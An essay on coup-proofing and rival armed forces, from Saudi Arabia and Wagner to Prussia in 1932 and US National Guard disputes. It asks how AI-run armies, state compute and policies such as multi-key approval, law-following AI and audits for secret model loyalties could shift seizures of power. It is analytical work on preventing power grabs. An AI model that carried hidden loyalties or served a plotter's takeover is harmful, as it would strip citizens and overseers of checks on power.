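For decades three branches of the Saudi royal family each controlled an armed force. Prince Sultan had the defence ministry, Prince Nayef had the interior ministry with its police and domestic intelligence, and Prince Abdullah had the National Guard, which he handed to his son Mutaib in 2010 after becoming king. No branch could easily overrule the others. This changed after Salman became king in 2015 and made his son Mohammed bin Salman defence minister. In June 2017 the king dismissed Nayef's son as interior minister and crown prince, and a month later he moved domestic intelligence to a new agency that answered to the king. On 4 November he dismissed Mutaib, and the authorities detained him in a Riyadh hotel along with other princes and businessmen. The Guard had roughly 100,000 troops, many from tribes with long ties to its leaders, but it did not resist.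 Its soldiers had received a lawful order from their king, and the man they might have rallied around was already in custody. Mutaib was freed about three weeks later after agreeing to pay more than $1 billion, according to an official.

Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, built up the Rapid Support Forces from militias that had fought for him in Darfur, and relied on them to protect him from the army. In April 2019, after months of protests, their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, joined the generals in removing him. Dagalo and the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, then shared power with civilians until October 2021, when the two men threw the civilians out. A later plan to restore civilian rule required the Rapid Support Forces to merge with the army. The army wanted the merger completed within two years, while Dagalo wanted ten. His force had its own income from gold and tens of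 thousands of fighters, some of them already based in the capital, so Burhan could not simply dismiss him. Fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, and each side accused the other of starting it. By early 2025 the war had driven about 12 million people from their homes.

Wagner, a Russian private army led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, did much of the fighting for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. On 10 June 2023 the defence ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. On the night of 23 June Prigozhin's men crossed into Russia and took over a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don without a serious fight, and a column set off for Moscow. President Putin called the mutiny treason in a televised address. Wagner shot down several military aircraft, but most ground units neither joined the mutiny nor tried to stop it. The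 column had come within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, by Prigozhin's account, when he accepted a deal arranged by the president of Belarus. Wagner then handed over more than 2,000 pieces of military equipment, according to the defence ministry. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months after the mutiny, and the ministry took over much of Wagner's work in Africa. Many of its fighters signed contracts with the ministry or Russia's National Guard.

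Singh's account fits the Russian soldiers who stood aside, and it also helps explain why their inaction was not enough for the mutiny to succeed. Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the military leadership, not Putin, and no senior commander announced support for him. Officers watching the column had little reason to expect a new government. In Sudan in 2023, by contrast, neither commander could safely stand aside, because each expected to lose his position if the other got his way.

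All three conflicts were over absorbing a rival force. The Saudi king absorbed the Guard quickly because he could lawfully replace its commander and nobody had time to organise. The Russian defence ministry gave Wagner three weeks' notice, and Wagner mutinied. The Sudanese army spent months negotiating with a force that was too strong to absorb, and the two went to war. A would-be sole ruler could easily conclude that he should strike without warning and replace a rival commander before the commander becomes too strong to dismiss.

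These cases became famous because something dramatic happened, so we cannot use them to estimate how often rival forces keep the peace. They also give little reason to expect that rival forces will protect citizens' rights. The Saudi balance protected princes from one another, and Wagner was defending its own independence. Sudan's two forces removed a dictator but then ousted the civilians who were supposed to replace him.

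### Machines that do not wait

No coup has yet involved an army made up mainly of machines, so any claim about how such an army would behave is inference. The commander in the earlier calculation stands aside because he fears being on the losing side. An automated weapon doesn't have that fear, so its response depends on its instructions and on who is allowed to change them.

The makers of a military AI system could instruct it to obey whoever holds the command, to stop when there is a dispute about who that is, or to defend the constitution. Stopping would suit a coup plotter, even though it sounds cautious. Soldiers who stand aside may change their minds if the coup starts to falter, but a stopped system would stay stopped until someone restarted it, and that person could be the plotter.

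A force that is certain to resist a coup could lead human commanders to resist too. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, and everyone knows that an automated guard will fight and has an 85 per cent chance of holding the capital. The coup then has a 15 per cent chance of success, which is low enough that commanders who would have stood aside would also resist. Officers can work this out in advance, so the guard might prevent the coup from starting.

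The same certainty could help a plotter who controls the machines. If everyone can see that his automated force has a 90 per cent chance of winning, commanders who would otherwise have waited do better by joining him, so he wouldn't need to win them over by bluffing on the radio.

### Less time to confer

Prigozhin's mutiny lasted about a day. In that time Putin gave a speech, regional governors declared their loyalty, and the president of Belarus negotiated an end to it. The drive from Rostov to Moscow is about 1,000 kilometres, so people had hours to contact one another while the mutineers were on the road.

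Robots would also have to travel, but AI could give a first mover many ways to act remotely. It could cut a ministry's communications, ground another force's drones, or lock officers out of their command systems within minutes. The other commanders might then have to decide what to do before speaking to one another. A coalition that needs several members to act, like the one in the four-holder example, could lose before it formed.

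Automated defenders could respond just as quickly if they did not have to wait for human approval. This would solve the problem of officers all waiting for someone else to move, but it would also leave no time for a person to notice a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

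False alarms are a serious problem because real coups are rare. Suppose the chance of a coup attempt in a given year is 1 per cent, and an automated force detects 95 per cent of attempts but raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the years without one. About two-thirds of its alarms will be false. If two such forces each have a 2 per cent chance a year of attacking by mistake, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is about a third.

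Some alarms would be hard to classify even with perfect information. For example, parliament may vote to remove a president, the president may call the vote illegal, and judges may disagree about who is right. Two forces built to defend the same constitution could then end up on opposite sides, even though each is following its instructions correctly.

The danger is smaller if the automatic response is not an attack. A force could guard the parliament, refuse new orders from either side, and keep the courts' communications working while people worked out what had happened. A false alarm might then cause only a few hours of disruption. But the force's refusal to fight might not deter a plotter who could win without its help.

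### A force that changes hands overnight

When the Saudi king replaced Mutaib, the Guard's officers obeyed the new commander, but they could have stalled, resigned or leaked his orders. In an automated force, the handover might require only a change to the list of people whose orders the machines accept. Whoever controls that list could take over the entire force by removing its commander, unless the machines had instructions to refuse unlawful orders and the new commander could not change those instructions.

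Automation would also weaken the effect for which De Bruin found the most support. Human members of a counterweight resist a coup partly because they fear for their jobs and safety if it succeeds, and robots would have no such motive. If robots replaced 10,000 guards and left 50 people in charge, a plotter would need to frighten, bribe or arrest only those 50.

Machines would solve a ruler's shortage of loyal people. Quinlivan estimates that a group with Iraq's age structure needs more than 70,000 members to provide 10,000 soldiers aged 20 to 39, even if every man of that age serves. Asad and Saddam had to keep their favoured groups reasonably content and make deals with others. A ruler with reliable robots would have less need to do either.

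He might also need counterweights less. Dividing an army is expensive, and Sudduth's review says it makes the army worse at fighting foreign enemies, because rival units seldom train together or share information. Pilster and Böhmelt found that attackers who did more coup-proofing than the defender lost more soldiers for each one they killed. The units that protect a ruler may also be of little use against rebels, which Powell (2017) argues is most likely when the ruler is reluctant to send them away from the capital. A ruler who no longer feared his own army could merge its rival parts and get a stronger force. He could easily defend the merger as military reform, but it would remove any restraint the rival commanders had provided.

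Plots would still be possible, but different people would probably lead them. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether senior officers or lower-ranking combat officers are behind it. An automated army would have far fewer combat officers, so the remaining danger would come from the people at the top and from engineers with access to the command systems, a group that coup research has not usually covered.

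The table compares a single chain of command with AI forces under separate control. "Evidence" here means studies of human armies, so applying their findings to machines is an inference.

| Question | Single chain of command | Separately controlled AI forces | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must a plotter control? | The one command system | Enough forces to defeat or deter the rest | Inference |
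| Is a military coup likely to succeed? | More likely | Less likely | Evidence, but studies disagree |
| Could a failed coup become a civil war? | Less likely | More likely | Evidence |
| Could a false alarm start a fight between forces? | Hardly | Yes, if they may attack without approval | Inference |
| How well would the forces fight a foreign enemy? | Better | Worse, unless AI makes coordination easy | Evidence for human forces, inference for AI |
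| Can a ruler use all the forces illegally? | Yes, unless the AI refuses | Yes, if he can replace every commander and the AI obeys | The Saudi case and inference |

Giving each military service its own AI would make it harder for an ambitious general to take over the country with one service alone. It would be weaker protection against a head of state who can dismiss the commanders. On a single day in February 2025, President Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to replace the head of the navy. Separate control would restrain a president only if he could not replace commanders so easily, or if their AI systems refused his unlawful orders.

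## Regional governments as a counterweight

An American president can dismiss a general but not a state governor. James Madison relied on the states' independence in *Federalist, no. 46*, published in January 1788, when New York was still deciding whether to ratify the US Constitution he had done much to design. Critics feared that the new federal government would raise an army and destroy the states. Madison responded by comparing the size of the largest army it could raise with that of the state militias that would oppose it.

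In Federalist No. 46, James Madison estimated that no country could keep more than a hundredth of its people in a standing army, which would give the federal government at most 25,000 to 30,000 men. The state militias would have nearly half a million armed citizens, outnumbering the federal army by between 17 and 20 to one.

The militias would also have leaders. Madison thought Europeans might be able to overthrow their kings if they had weapons, but he was certain they would succeed if they also had local governments to direct them. Such leadership helps with a problem Singh found in military coups, where people who oppose the plotters do nothing because each doubts that the others will resist. A governor can tell a whole state at once that its government intends to resist.

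Madison also expected people to have plenty of warning. The federal government would need years to build a dangerous army, and the money and recruits would have to come from the people it meant to oppress. He thought it absurd that they would keep supplying both while they watched "the gathering storm".

Madison concluded in Federalist No. 46 that if the federal government depends on the people, that dependence will restrain it. If it does not, it will lose their confidence, and the states will defeat it with the people's support. His argument leaves out a president whom half the country supports. Such a president might have the willing help of half the governors against the rest.

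### If machines do the fighting

Madison's hundredth is a limit on people, because a country has to feed and pay its soldiers and lose their work. Suppose each of his 30,000 federal soldiers directed k machines, and each machine could fight as well as one militiaman. The two sides would be equal when

30,000 × (1 + k) = 500,000,

which makes k about 16. With 17 machines per soldier, the federal army would be stronger even if every militiaman turned out against it. The states could buy machines as well, but the balance would then depend on who had the factories, chips and electricity. Popular support would still help a state find engineers and money, but it would no longer decide the size of the armies.

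The states lost their numerical advantage long before AI. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops and roughly 430,000 members of the National Guard, the modern successor to the militias, so active-duty troops now outnumber the Guard about three to one. The states also could not count on the years of warning Madison expected if the threat were a cyberattack.

### Prussia gives way

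In 1932, Germany's national government took over the state of Prussia in a day, even though Prussia had about three-fifths of the country's people. Prussia also had its own police force of some 90,000, nearly as many as the 100,000 men in the national army.

Prussia's coalition government, led by Social Democrats, had lost its majority in April. Nazis and Communists held more than half the seats in the new parliament but would not govern together, so the old ministers stayed on as caretakers. In June the German chancellor, Franz von Papen, lifted a national ban on Nazi uniforms, and political violence killed 99 people in the following weeks, according to Beck's *The Death of the Prussian Republic* (1959). Papen then used the violence as evidence that Prussia could not keep order.

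On 20 July 1932 the German chancellor, Franz von Papen, met three Prussian ministers, who expected to discuss finance and agriculture. He told them that President Hindenburg had used the constitution's emergency powers to put him in charge of Prussia. Carl Severing, the minister responsible for the police, replied that he would "yield only to force". Soldiers arrested Berlin's police chief, and Severing gave up his office when the new chief arrived with two officers.

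The ministers had several reasons for not fighting:

- They expected to lose to the army. Beck thinks the police would probably have stayed loyal but that the result would have been a hopeless and bloody revolt. Schönhoven, in *Strategie des Nichtstuns*, cites later research suggesting that the police would have been of little use in defending the republic.
- If they called out the republican militia, Papen might use the Nazi paramilitaries, and a dispute between two governments would become a civil war.
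- A general strike had little chance during the Depression, when millions of people were looking for work. The labour movement was also split, and the Communists treated the Social Democrats as their main enemy.
- An election was less than two weeks away, and the ministers expected to win in court.
- They believed in obeying the law. To use force against a presidential decree, they would have had to put political necessity above the constitution, which was what they accused Papen of doing.

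The court refused within days to suspend the takeover. In October it ruled that Papen could run Prussia temporarily but that the old ministers were still its legal representatives in some matters. They kept holding cabinet meetings while Papen's commissioners ran the ministries and replaced senior officials and police chiefs. Papen had taken over the Prussian police intact, and when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his ally Hermann Göring took charge of the force.

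Historians still argue about whether the ministers should have fought. Beck thinks they were sensible not to, but he also sets out the arguments for fighting. The national government might have been unprepared for resistance, and five months later General Kurt von Schleicher, who had helped to plan the takeover, shrank from a civil war against opponents less well armed than the Prussian police. Schönhoven considers armed resistance hopeless and notes that the Nazis lost many votes in November, so playing for time was not foolish. Even if he is right, the case is discouraging, because it shows sensible ministers with a large police force giving way when waiting looked better than fighting at each stage.

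### Moscow resists

On 19 August 1991 the head of the KGB, the Soviet defence minister and several colleagues announced that President Mikhail Gorbachev was ill and that they were taking power. They were holding him at his holiday home in Crimea. *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later* (Savranskaya, 2011) explains that he had been due to sign a treaty on 20 August that would have given the Soviet republics more power. The plotters sent about 4,000 soldiers and 350 tanks into Moscow.

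The government of Russia, the largest republic, became the centre of resistance. It had very little force of its own, only a small version of a defence ministry under General Konstantin Kobets, described in *Moscow in 1991, Grozny in 1995*, a reporter's eyewitness account in The Moscow Times. But it had several advantages that Prussia's ministers had lacked.

Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had won a popular election two months before the August 1991 coup. The Centre for European Reform's *The Moscow coup(s) of 1991* contrasts this with Gorbachev, who owed his position to a vote in the Soviet parliament. Yeltsin also had the law on his side because he was demanding the return of the lawful head of state, whereas in Prussia the lawful head of state had signed the order removing the regional government.

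The plotters could not rely on their own forces. A KGB unit surrounded Yeltsin's house on the first morning but did not arrest him, and he reached the Russian parliament building by nine o'clock. A tank officer outside the building declared his loyalty to Russia's government. The deputy commander of the airborne troops secretly told the defenders when the plotters planned to attack.

Yeltsin used the time this gave him to call for a strike, tell local officials to follow Russian law and promise an amnesty to soldiers who changed sides. His staff spread the message by leaflet, radio and an early computer network, and crowds built barricades around the parliament. Papen had given the Prussians no such opportunity. The national government usually sent a state a formal complaint before using emergency powers against it, and Beck presumes that Papen skipped this step to stop the Prussians from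 organising.

Accounts differ on why the assault never came. Savranskaya writes that key army units disobeyed orders and sided with the democrats. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995) concludes that only a few troops went over to Yeltsin, and that the defence minister gave up because storming a building surrounded by crowds might have caused a massacre or even a civil war. According to The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011), the plotters refused to put their orders in writing, and commanders suspected that the army would be blamed for any deaths. These explanations are reasonably compatible, since an officer can help the resistance without joining it by refusing to shoot.

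An automated force would not have had these worries. But a system that recorded every order might at least have deterred plotters who were afraid to sign anything, provided they couldn't delete the record.

Several Russian provinces supported the coup instead of resisting it as Madison would have hoped. Yeltsin's officials later found that nearly 70 per cent of local Communist Party committees had backed it or tried to stay neutral. Yeltsin was also seeking power for himself. The Centre for European Reform calls him the prime mover in a second "coup", which began as soon as the first was announced. By the end of the year the Soviet Union no longer existed. In October 1993, as president of independent Russia, he ordered tanks to fire on the same parliament building during a struggle with its members.

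### Who commands the National Guard

A governor normally commands a state's National Guard, but the president can take it over. Since 1933 its members have enlisted in both a state force and a federal reserve, and the federal government pays for most of their equipment. In *Perpich* (1990) the Supreme Court ruled that a governor could not stop the federal government from sending Guard members abroad for training.

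In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the Arkansas National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock, in defiance of a federal court. President Eisenhower put the whole Arkansas Guard under federal command and sent in about a thousand paratroopers. Members of the same Guard then protected the students. The governor was breaking the law, which is a good reason for presidents to have this power. But it also means a state cannot count on its Guard to oppose a president, who can take command of it with one order.

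On 7 June 2025, after protests against immigration raids, President Trump began taking control of California National Guard troops, eventually about 4,000, against the wishes of Governor Gavin Newsom. He relied on a law that applies to invasions, rebellions, and cases where the president is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. Judge Charles Breyer ruled for California on 12 June. An appeals court suspended his order the same day and later held that judges should give the president's decision great deference.

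In October Trump tried to send National Guard troops to Portland and Chicago. In Oregon, Judge Karin Immergut, whom Trump had appointed, blocked him from using the state's own Guard, and then from using troops from California and Texas instead. A judge in Illinois stopped the Chicago deployment within days of the state's lawsuit.

On 23 December the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the administration in the Illinois case. The majority thought that "regular forces" probably meant the US military. On that reading, the president can use this law only where the military could lawfully enforce federal law but would not be enough to do so. The ruling was preliminary, but on 31 December Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. Newsom regained command of the last California troops the same day, almost seven months after losing it.

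The states did better in court than Prussia had, and the administration complied. But the Supreme Court did not decide what the president may do under the Insurrection Act, an older law that lets him use the Guard and the army against rebellion or serious obstruction of federal law. In 1827 the Court held that the president alone decides whether such an emergency exists. Trump threatened to use the Act in Minneapolis in January 2026.

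The states were also divided. Texas's governor supported sending his state's National Guard to Illinois over the objections of Illinois's governor. A president with friendly governors can use some states' forces against others, a possibility Madison's dilemma omits.

About twenty states also have a defence force that the president cannot take over, but these forces are tiny. State and local police are a more serious force, with over 700,000 officers, though they answer to thousands of different sheriffs, mayors and chiefs.

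### What AI a state government has

States buy most of the AI they use from companies. Pennsylvania, for example, gave 175 employees ChatGPT in a trial that began in 2024. States don't control the systems they use this way, and a company could withdraw access if the federal government put enough pressure on it.

A California law signed in September 2025, SB 53, set up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would preferably be based at the University of California. The design is due by 1 January 2027, but under the law even the design work depends on funding from the legislature.

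Empire AI, a group of New York universities with more than $500 million in public and private funding, already runs a supercomputer in Buffalo. It started with about a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, while xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis opened in 2024 with 100,000. The supercomputer is also for university research, so the governor might not be able to use it in a crisis.

States host far more compute than they own. Virginia and Texas both have enormous data centres, but owning the land under a data centre or policing the road outside does not give a government access to the systems inside. A state can threaten to refuse permits or withdraw tax breaks, but these threats work best before a company builds.

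Regulation gives states more influence. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could give California some warning about models that do not appear in public rankings, although the companies write the assessments themselves. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties.

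States also have power over companies through corporate and charity law. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and it needed both states' attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. In return, they obtained commitments, including one to keep a safety committee that can halt a model's release. No federal agency had obtained as much control over how the company governs itself, but the two states could bargain only because OpenAI wanted to restructure.

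### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision on 1 July. Supporters tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again.

Trump then acted on his own, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace many state AI laws with a single national approach.

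If a national law removed the states' rules without replacing them, fewer officials outside the president's control would have a right to know what AI companies are building. The case for national rules is still reasonable, because a company that sells the same model everywhere would rather not follow fifty sets of requirements, and California can in practice set policy for people who cannot vote there.

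An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an act of Congress. Congress had not agreed on a general override by October 2026. SB 53 remained in force, and New York was preparing to enforce the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027. Under the December order, the proposed national law should also not override state rules on data centres or on how states buy and use AI. If Congress respects that exception, states could lose much of their power over developers but could still build public computing clusters like CalCompute.

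### Could a region run frontier AI against the centre's wishes?

A state could run a fairly good model. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory, which is just enough to hold it. A thousand chips would make 125 of these servers, drawing about 1.3 megawatts before cooling. Ordinary backup generators can supply that much power.

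Such a cluster could look for flaws in the state's networks, search documents for evidence of a plot, or keep public services working after a supplier cut them off. It could not match a first mover with a million similar chips. It would also fall behind if developers stopped releasing open models. At the recent pace of software progress, a year without new versions would put it behind by a factor of more than six, on top of any gap it started with.

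Running the newest models without the centre's consent would be much harder, as the table suggests.

| Requirement | What a state could use | How the federal government could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Open models it has already copied | Press developers to withhold new ones |
| Chips | Machines that the state or its universities own | Block further sales |
| Electricity | Local power stations and backup generators | Give emergency orders to power companies |
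| Networks | A closed network between state buildings | Close or take over public networks after proclaiming a threat of war |
| Territory | State and local police | Send the army or take command of the Guard |

Texas has the best chance of any US state of acting as a counterweight because most of it is on a separate electricity grid and it has some of the country's largest data centres. But the US energy secretary has issued emergency orders to the Texas grid before, and AI chips come from abroad through a few companies that the federal government can regulate.

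A governor might try to seize a private data centre. California law lets the governor commandeer private property during a state of emergency, with compensation for the owner. The police could probably enter the building within an hour, but they would need the company's engineers to run anything inside. The company could also delete the weights there remotely and keep operating from another state. If the company's leaders were willing to help, the governor would not need to seize the data centre and could instead use the police to protect it from the first mover.

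A state would therefore be a weak holder of frontier AI, and would hardly hold the newest models at all. Its legal powers are harder to replace. States run American elections, including those for president. In January 2021 President Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there, and Raffensperger refused. He could do so without soldiers or computers because Georgia had the power to certify the result. A ruler with an automated army could ignore such a certification, but that would show everyone, including any undecided commanders and companies, that he was breaking the law.

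### Unitary states

In a unitary state, the national parliament can change or abolish regional governments by ordinary law. The British Parliament abolished the Greater London Council in 1986 after years of conflict between the council's Labour leaders and Margaret Thatcher's government. In France, the national government appoints a prefect to represent it in each department and direct the state's security forces there. A French regional president who wanted to resist a would-be sole ruler would have no police to command.

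Catalonia had about 17,000 police of its own when its parliament declared independence from Spain in October 2017. The Spanish government used its constitutional powers to dismiss the region's leaders and police chief, and the force obeyed. Catalonia was trying to secede, but the same method would work against a region resisting a would-be dictator.

A unitary state has to rely on counterweights other than regional governments. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the national parliament. Members climbed the fence to get in, staff blocked the doors with furniture, and the soldiers were reluctant to use force. Parliament voted to end martial law within about two and a half hours, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. Parliament did not need a regional government to stop him, but the vote would have been much harder to hold if the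 soldiers had been machines under his command.

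## Proposals for keeping several holders in balance, and their costs

When South Korea's president sent troops to parliament, each soldier could decide on the spot how forcefully to carry out the order. If machines replace soldiers, somebody has to decide in advance whom the machines obey and when they refuse. Several proposals try to settle these rules early, while nobody knows who will be in a position to abuse the machines. Others try to stop any one holder from getting so far ahead that its rivals can no longer check it.

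### Dividing the army's AI

Forethought wants armed forces to buy autonomous weapons from several providers, so that a provider that had corrupted its own weapons would not have enough of them for a coup. The rule has to cover AI developers as well as manufacturers, because separate manufacturers might all use one company's AI to design and pilot their weapons. A defence ministry would carry out the rule, and some units would get worse AI because of it. A would-be ruler could undo it through ordinary purchasing decisions, since standardising on the best system would look like good management.

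Having several providers does not protect against a commander who controls all the machines. Forethought suggests two ways to limit such a commander. Different junior officers could each control a small group of weapons, so that a general could use them only through people who might refuse. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could operate as one force but accept orders only when several officials approve. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court could veto unlawful orders.

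Suppose five officials vote on each order. Each approves 90 per cent of lawful orders, missing the rest because they are unreachable or make a mistake, and 30 per cent of unlawful ones. If three approvals are enough, 99 per cent of lawful orders pass, but so do 16 per cent of unlawful ones. Requiring all five approvals lets through only 0.2 per cent of unlawful orders, but it also blocks 41 per cent of lawful ones, which no army could accept in a war. These figures assume that the officials decide independently. If the president can replace anyone who votes no, the requirement will only delay him.

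Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch that works even if the AI misbehaves. This would help against a corrupted model, but whoever held the switch could disarm the defenders, so it would need several keys too. A more tentative suggestion is to ban autonomous weapons from firing on citizens at home and leave any domestic uprising to human soldiers. Witnesses could easily recognise a breach, but the rule would also stop an automated guard from firing on human coup plotters.

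Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) points out that US rules on autonomous weapons rest on a Defense Department directive that officials could withdraw at any time. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military. Forethought suggests that Congress could use the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass every year to limit how much autonomous force one person may command. A president can't repeal such a limit alone, but a friendly Congress could drop it from a later bill.

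### Giving legislatures, courts and auditors the same tools

A legislature with AI as good as the president's would have a better chance of spotting a plan to get around the constitution. Forethought's 2025 report would decide how widely to share each capability according to how dangerous it is:

- Developers would sell AI for planning and strategy to the public where possible. Otherwise legislators from all parties, auditors and other trusted outsiders would get the same access as the head of state.
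- People who defend critical systems would get powerful hacking tools before anyone else, and several parties would watch how they used them.
- Military research tools would stay in few hands, with both the executive and the legislature supervising them.

Access to a model is also weaker than control of it here. A would-be ruler could press a company to close a congressional committee's account, but a copy on Congress's own computers would be harder to take away. Even then, the executive would have the advantage if it could run a million copies of the model and the committee only a hundred. Forethought acknowledges that the compute needed to get the best results may be concentrated even when access to the model is not.

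American policy has partly moved away from balance. According to Forethought, a recent executive order gives some parts of the government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If AI output doubles every 4.5 months, a month's head start gives them about 1.2 times the output of those who have to wait. If it doubles every month, they get twice as much. Giving congressional staff access on the same day would remove that advantage, but more people could then leak or misuse the model.

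Forethought's 2026 proposals also cover inspection. Agencies would have to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, and software would report suspicious activity to congressional committees or a special court. Whistleblowers in national security would be free to talk to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, would get more staff able to examine AI. AI companies often cannot do this work themselves, because their government contracts forbid them to keep any data.

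Logs could make an automated ministry easier to inspect than a human one, since officials do not write down everything they think. But if a government's AI takes ten million actions a day and the software checking the logs wrongly flags one in ten thousand, inspectors will face a thousand false alarms every day. They will need AI to sort them, preferably one that the government AI's developer did not build.

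A president could defeat the system by classifying the logs, cutting the auditors' funding or running a second AI that isn't logged. But the head of the Government Accountability Office serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president, so that office would be a better place to keep the logs than any executive agency. Detailed records of military operations would also be a valuable target for foreign spies. Forethought concedes that some of its rules may slow AI adoption, and that protecting a democracy is pointless if that democracy then loses to a foreign competitor.

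### AI that puts the law before its maker

The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that companies should have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training a model to do otherwise. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar idea in detail, with AI agents that would serve the people they work for but refuse illegal orders and not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

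O'Keefe and colleagues think governments need such AI most, because the usual threat of punishment does not work on machines. In one of their examples, a prison warden tricks the medical staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system running the prison did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, since the AI is not a legal person, the staff were deceived, and the state may be immune.

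They propose testing AI agents before a government puts them in sensitive jobs and rejecting those that do not follow the law reliably enough. Lawmakers could also place duties on anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent. Courts could set aside official decisions that came from lawless AI. Government AI agents might refuse to deal with other agents that could not prove they followed the law, which would hinder a plotter whose AI needed to use a ministry's systems.

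Relying on companies to refuse fails if a plotter finds one willing supplier, and the D.C. Circuit has allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic partly because its models might refuse to act. A law requiring every model in government to refuse unlawful orders could fix this weakness. No supplier could then win a contract by leaving the refusal out, and the Pentagon could hardly call it a defect.

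The obvious way around law-following AI is to change the law. In an executive coup, a loyal legislature may legalise each step, and the AI would then carry it out. A leader could also claim emergency powers, as Papen did in Prussia, where the court took three months to give its final ruling. An AI system would have had to either help him by obeying the decree or refuse, and so interpret the constitution before the judges did. It might try to predict what a court would decide, but that helps only while the courts are independent.

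O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe several other difficulties. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. Somebody has to decide whether the AI should follow a statute's literal wording or its purpose. A model might learn that men commit more violent crime and then refuse a request from a man that it would accept from a woman. A model that had to consult a lawyer about every legal question would be too slow to be worth using.

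Checking that a model serves only the law can also shift power from companies to the government. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar gave the example of a well-meaning company that might secretly build in a way to deactivate its systems if the government misused them to seize power. An audit for secret loyalties would remove this protection along with any dangerous loyalties. Government oversight of AI companies similarly makes a coup by a company less likely but may make abuse by the government easier. An auditor who reports to the legislature and the courts as well as the president would reduce that problem.

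### Limiting the leader's advantage

Cotra also proposes making companies sell outsiders any model they use internally. This would remove most of the hidden lead a company gains by keeping a model to itself. Cotra says a third party would have to verify that companies complied.

A company could still set an absurdly high price, claim it had too few chips to serve customers, or call its best model an unfinished experiment. Buyers also wouldn't control the model, so the company might cut them off in a crisis. The main drawback is that anyone could buy help with hacking or weapons design. Lawmakers would want exceptions for those abilities, but the same abilities are among the most useful for a coup, and each exception would leave only a few people with access to them.

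Selling weights would give rivals more independence. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers requiring the leading developer to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. (Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra chips. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people at most tasks.) At the recent pace of software progress, a tenfold gap would take about 15 months to open, or less if the leader also bought more chips, so the rule would have little effect on today's close competitors. If software efficiency doubled every month, the gap would open in a little over three months, and the rule would keep a developer with a short lead from becoming far more capable than its rivals.

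A rival that bought the leading company's weights but had few chips would still be weak, and each buyer would give spies another place to steal the weights. The regulator would probably be part of the executive branch, so a president allied with the leading company could declare its weights too sensitive to sell. The law would need to let competitors challenge that decision in court.

Vitalik Buterin favours a broader policy of using the law to spread technology, through measures such as common technical standards and bans on non-compete agreements. California already refuses to enforce most of these agreements. Under this policy, discoveries would reach other holders sooner, at least while human employees still understood them. But a company that must share its inventions has less reason to pay for them, and knowledge that spreads easily at home will probably reach foreign competitors too.

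### One national project or several

All these measures assume that a country has several developers. Many people who worry about AI have serious reasons for preferring one national project.

A single project would be easier to guard because it would have fewer systems to protect, more money to spend and probably the best security the government can provide. Suppose three companies each have a 3 per cent chance a year of having their model weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 8.7 per cent, so a single project would be safer unless its own annual risk were higher than that. If AI makes it much easier to build terrible weapons than to defend against them, even one theft could be catastrophic.

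A single project would also have no domestic competitor to race. Companies in a close race may skip safety tests because a rival would overtake them while they waited, and the least careful company can endanger everyone. Pooling the country's chips might increase its lead over China, so the project could slow down just before building AI that people might not be able to control. The country would also have to get through that dangerous step safely only once, rather than once for each developer.

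Forethought gives reasons to doubt some of these benefits. A national project would be a more attractive target, so it might face earlier and stronger attacks. China might also respond to it by merging its own developers and speeding up. A government could instead require strong security from several companies and regulate the race between them. Companies also sometimes publish safety research, expose one another's mistakes and compete to look safer.

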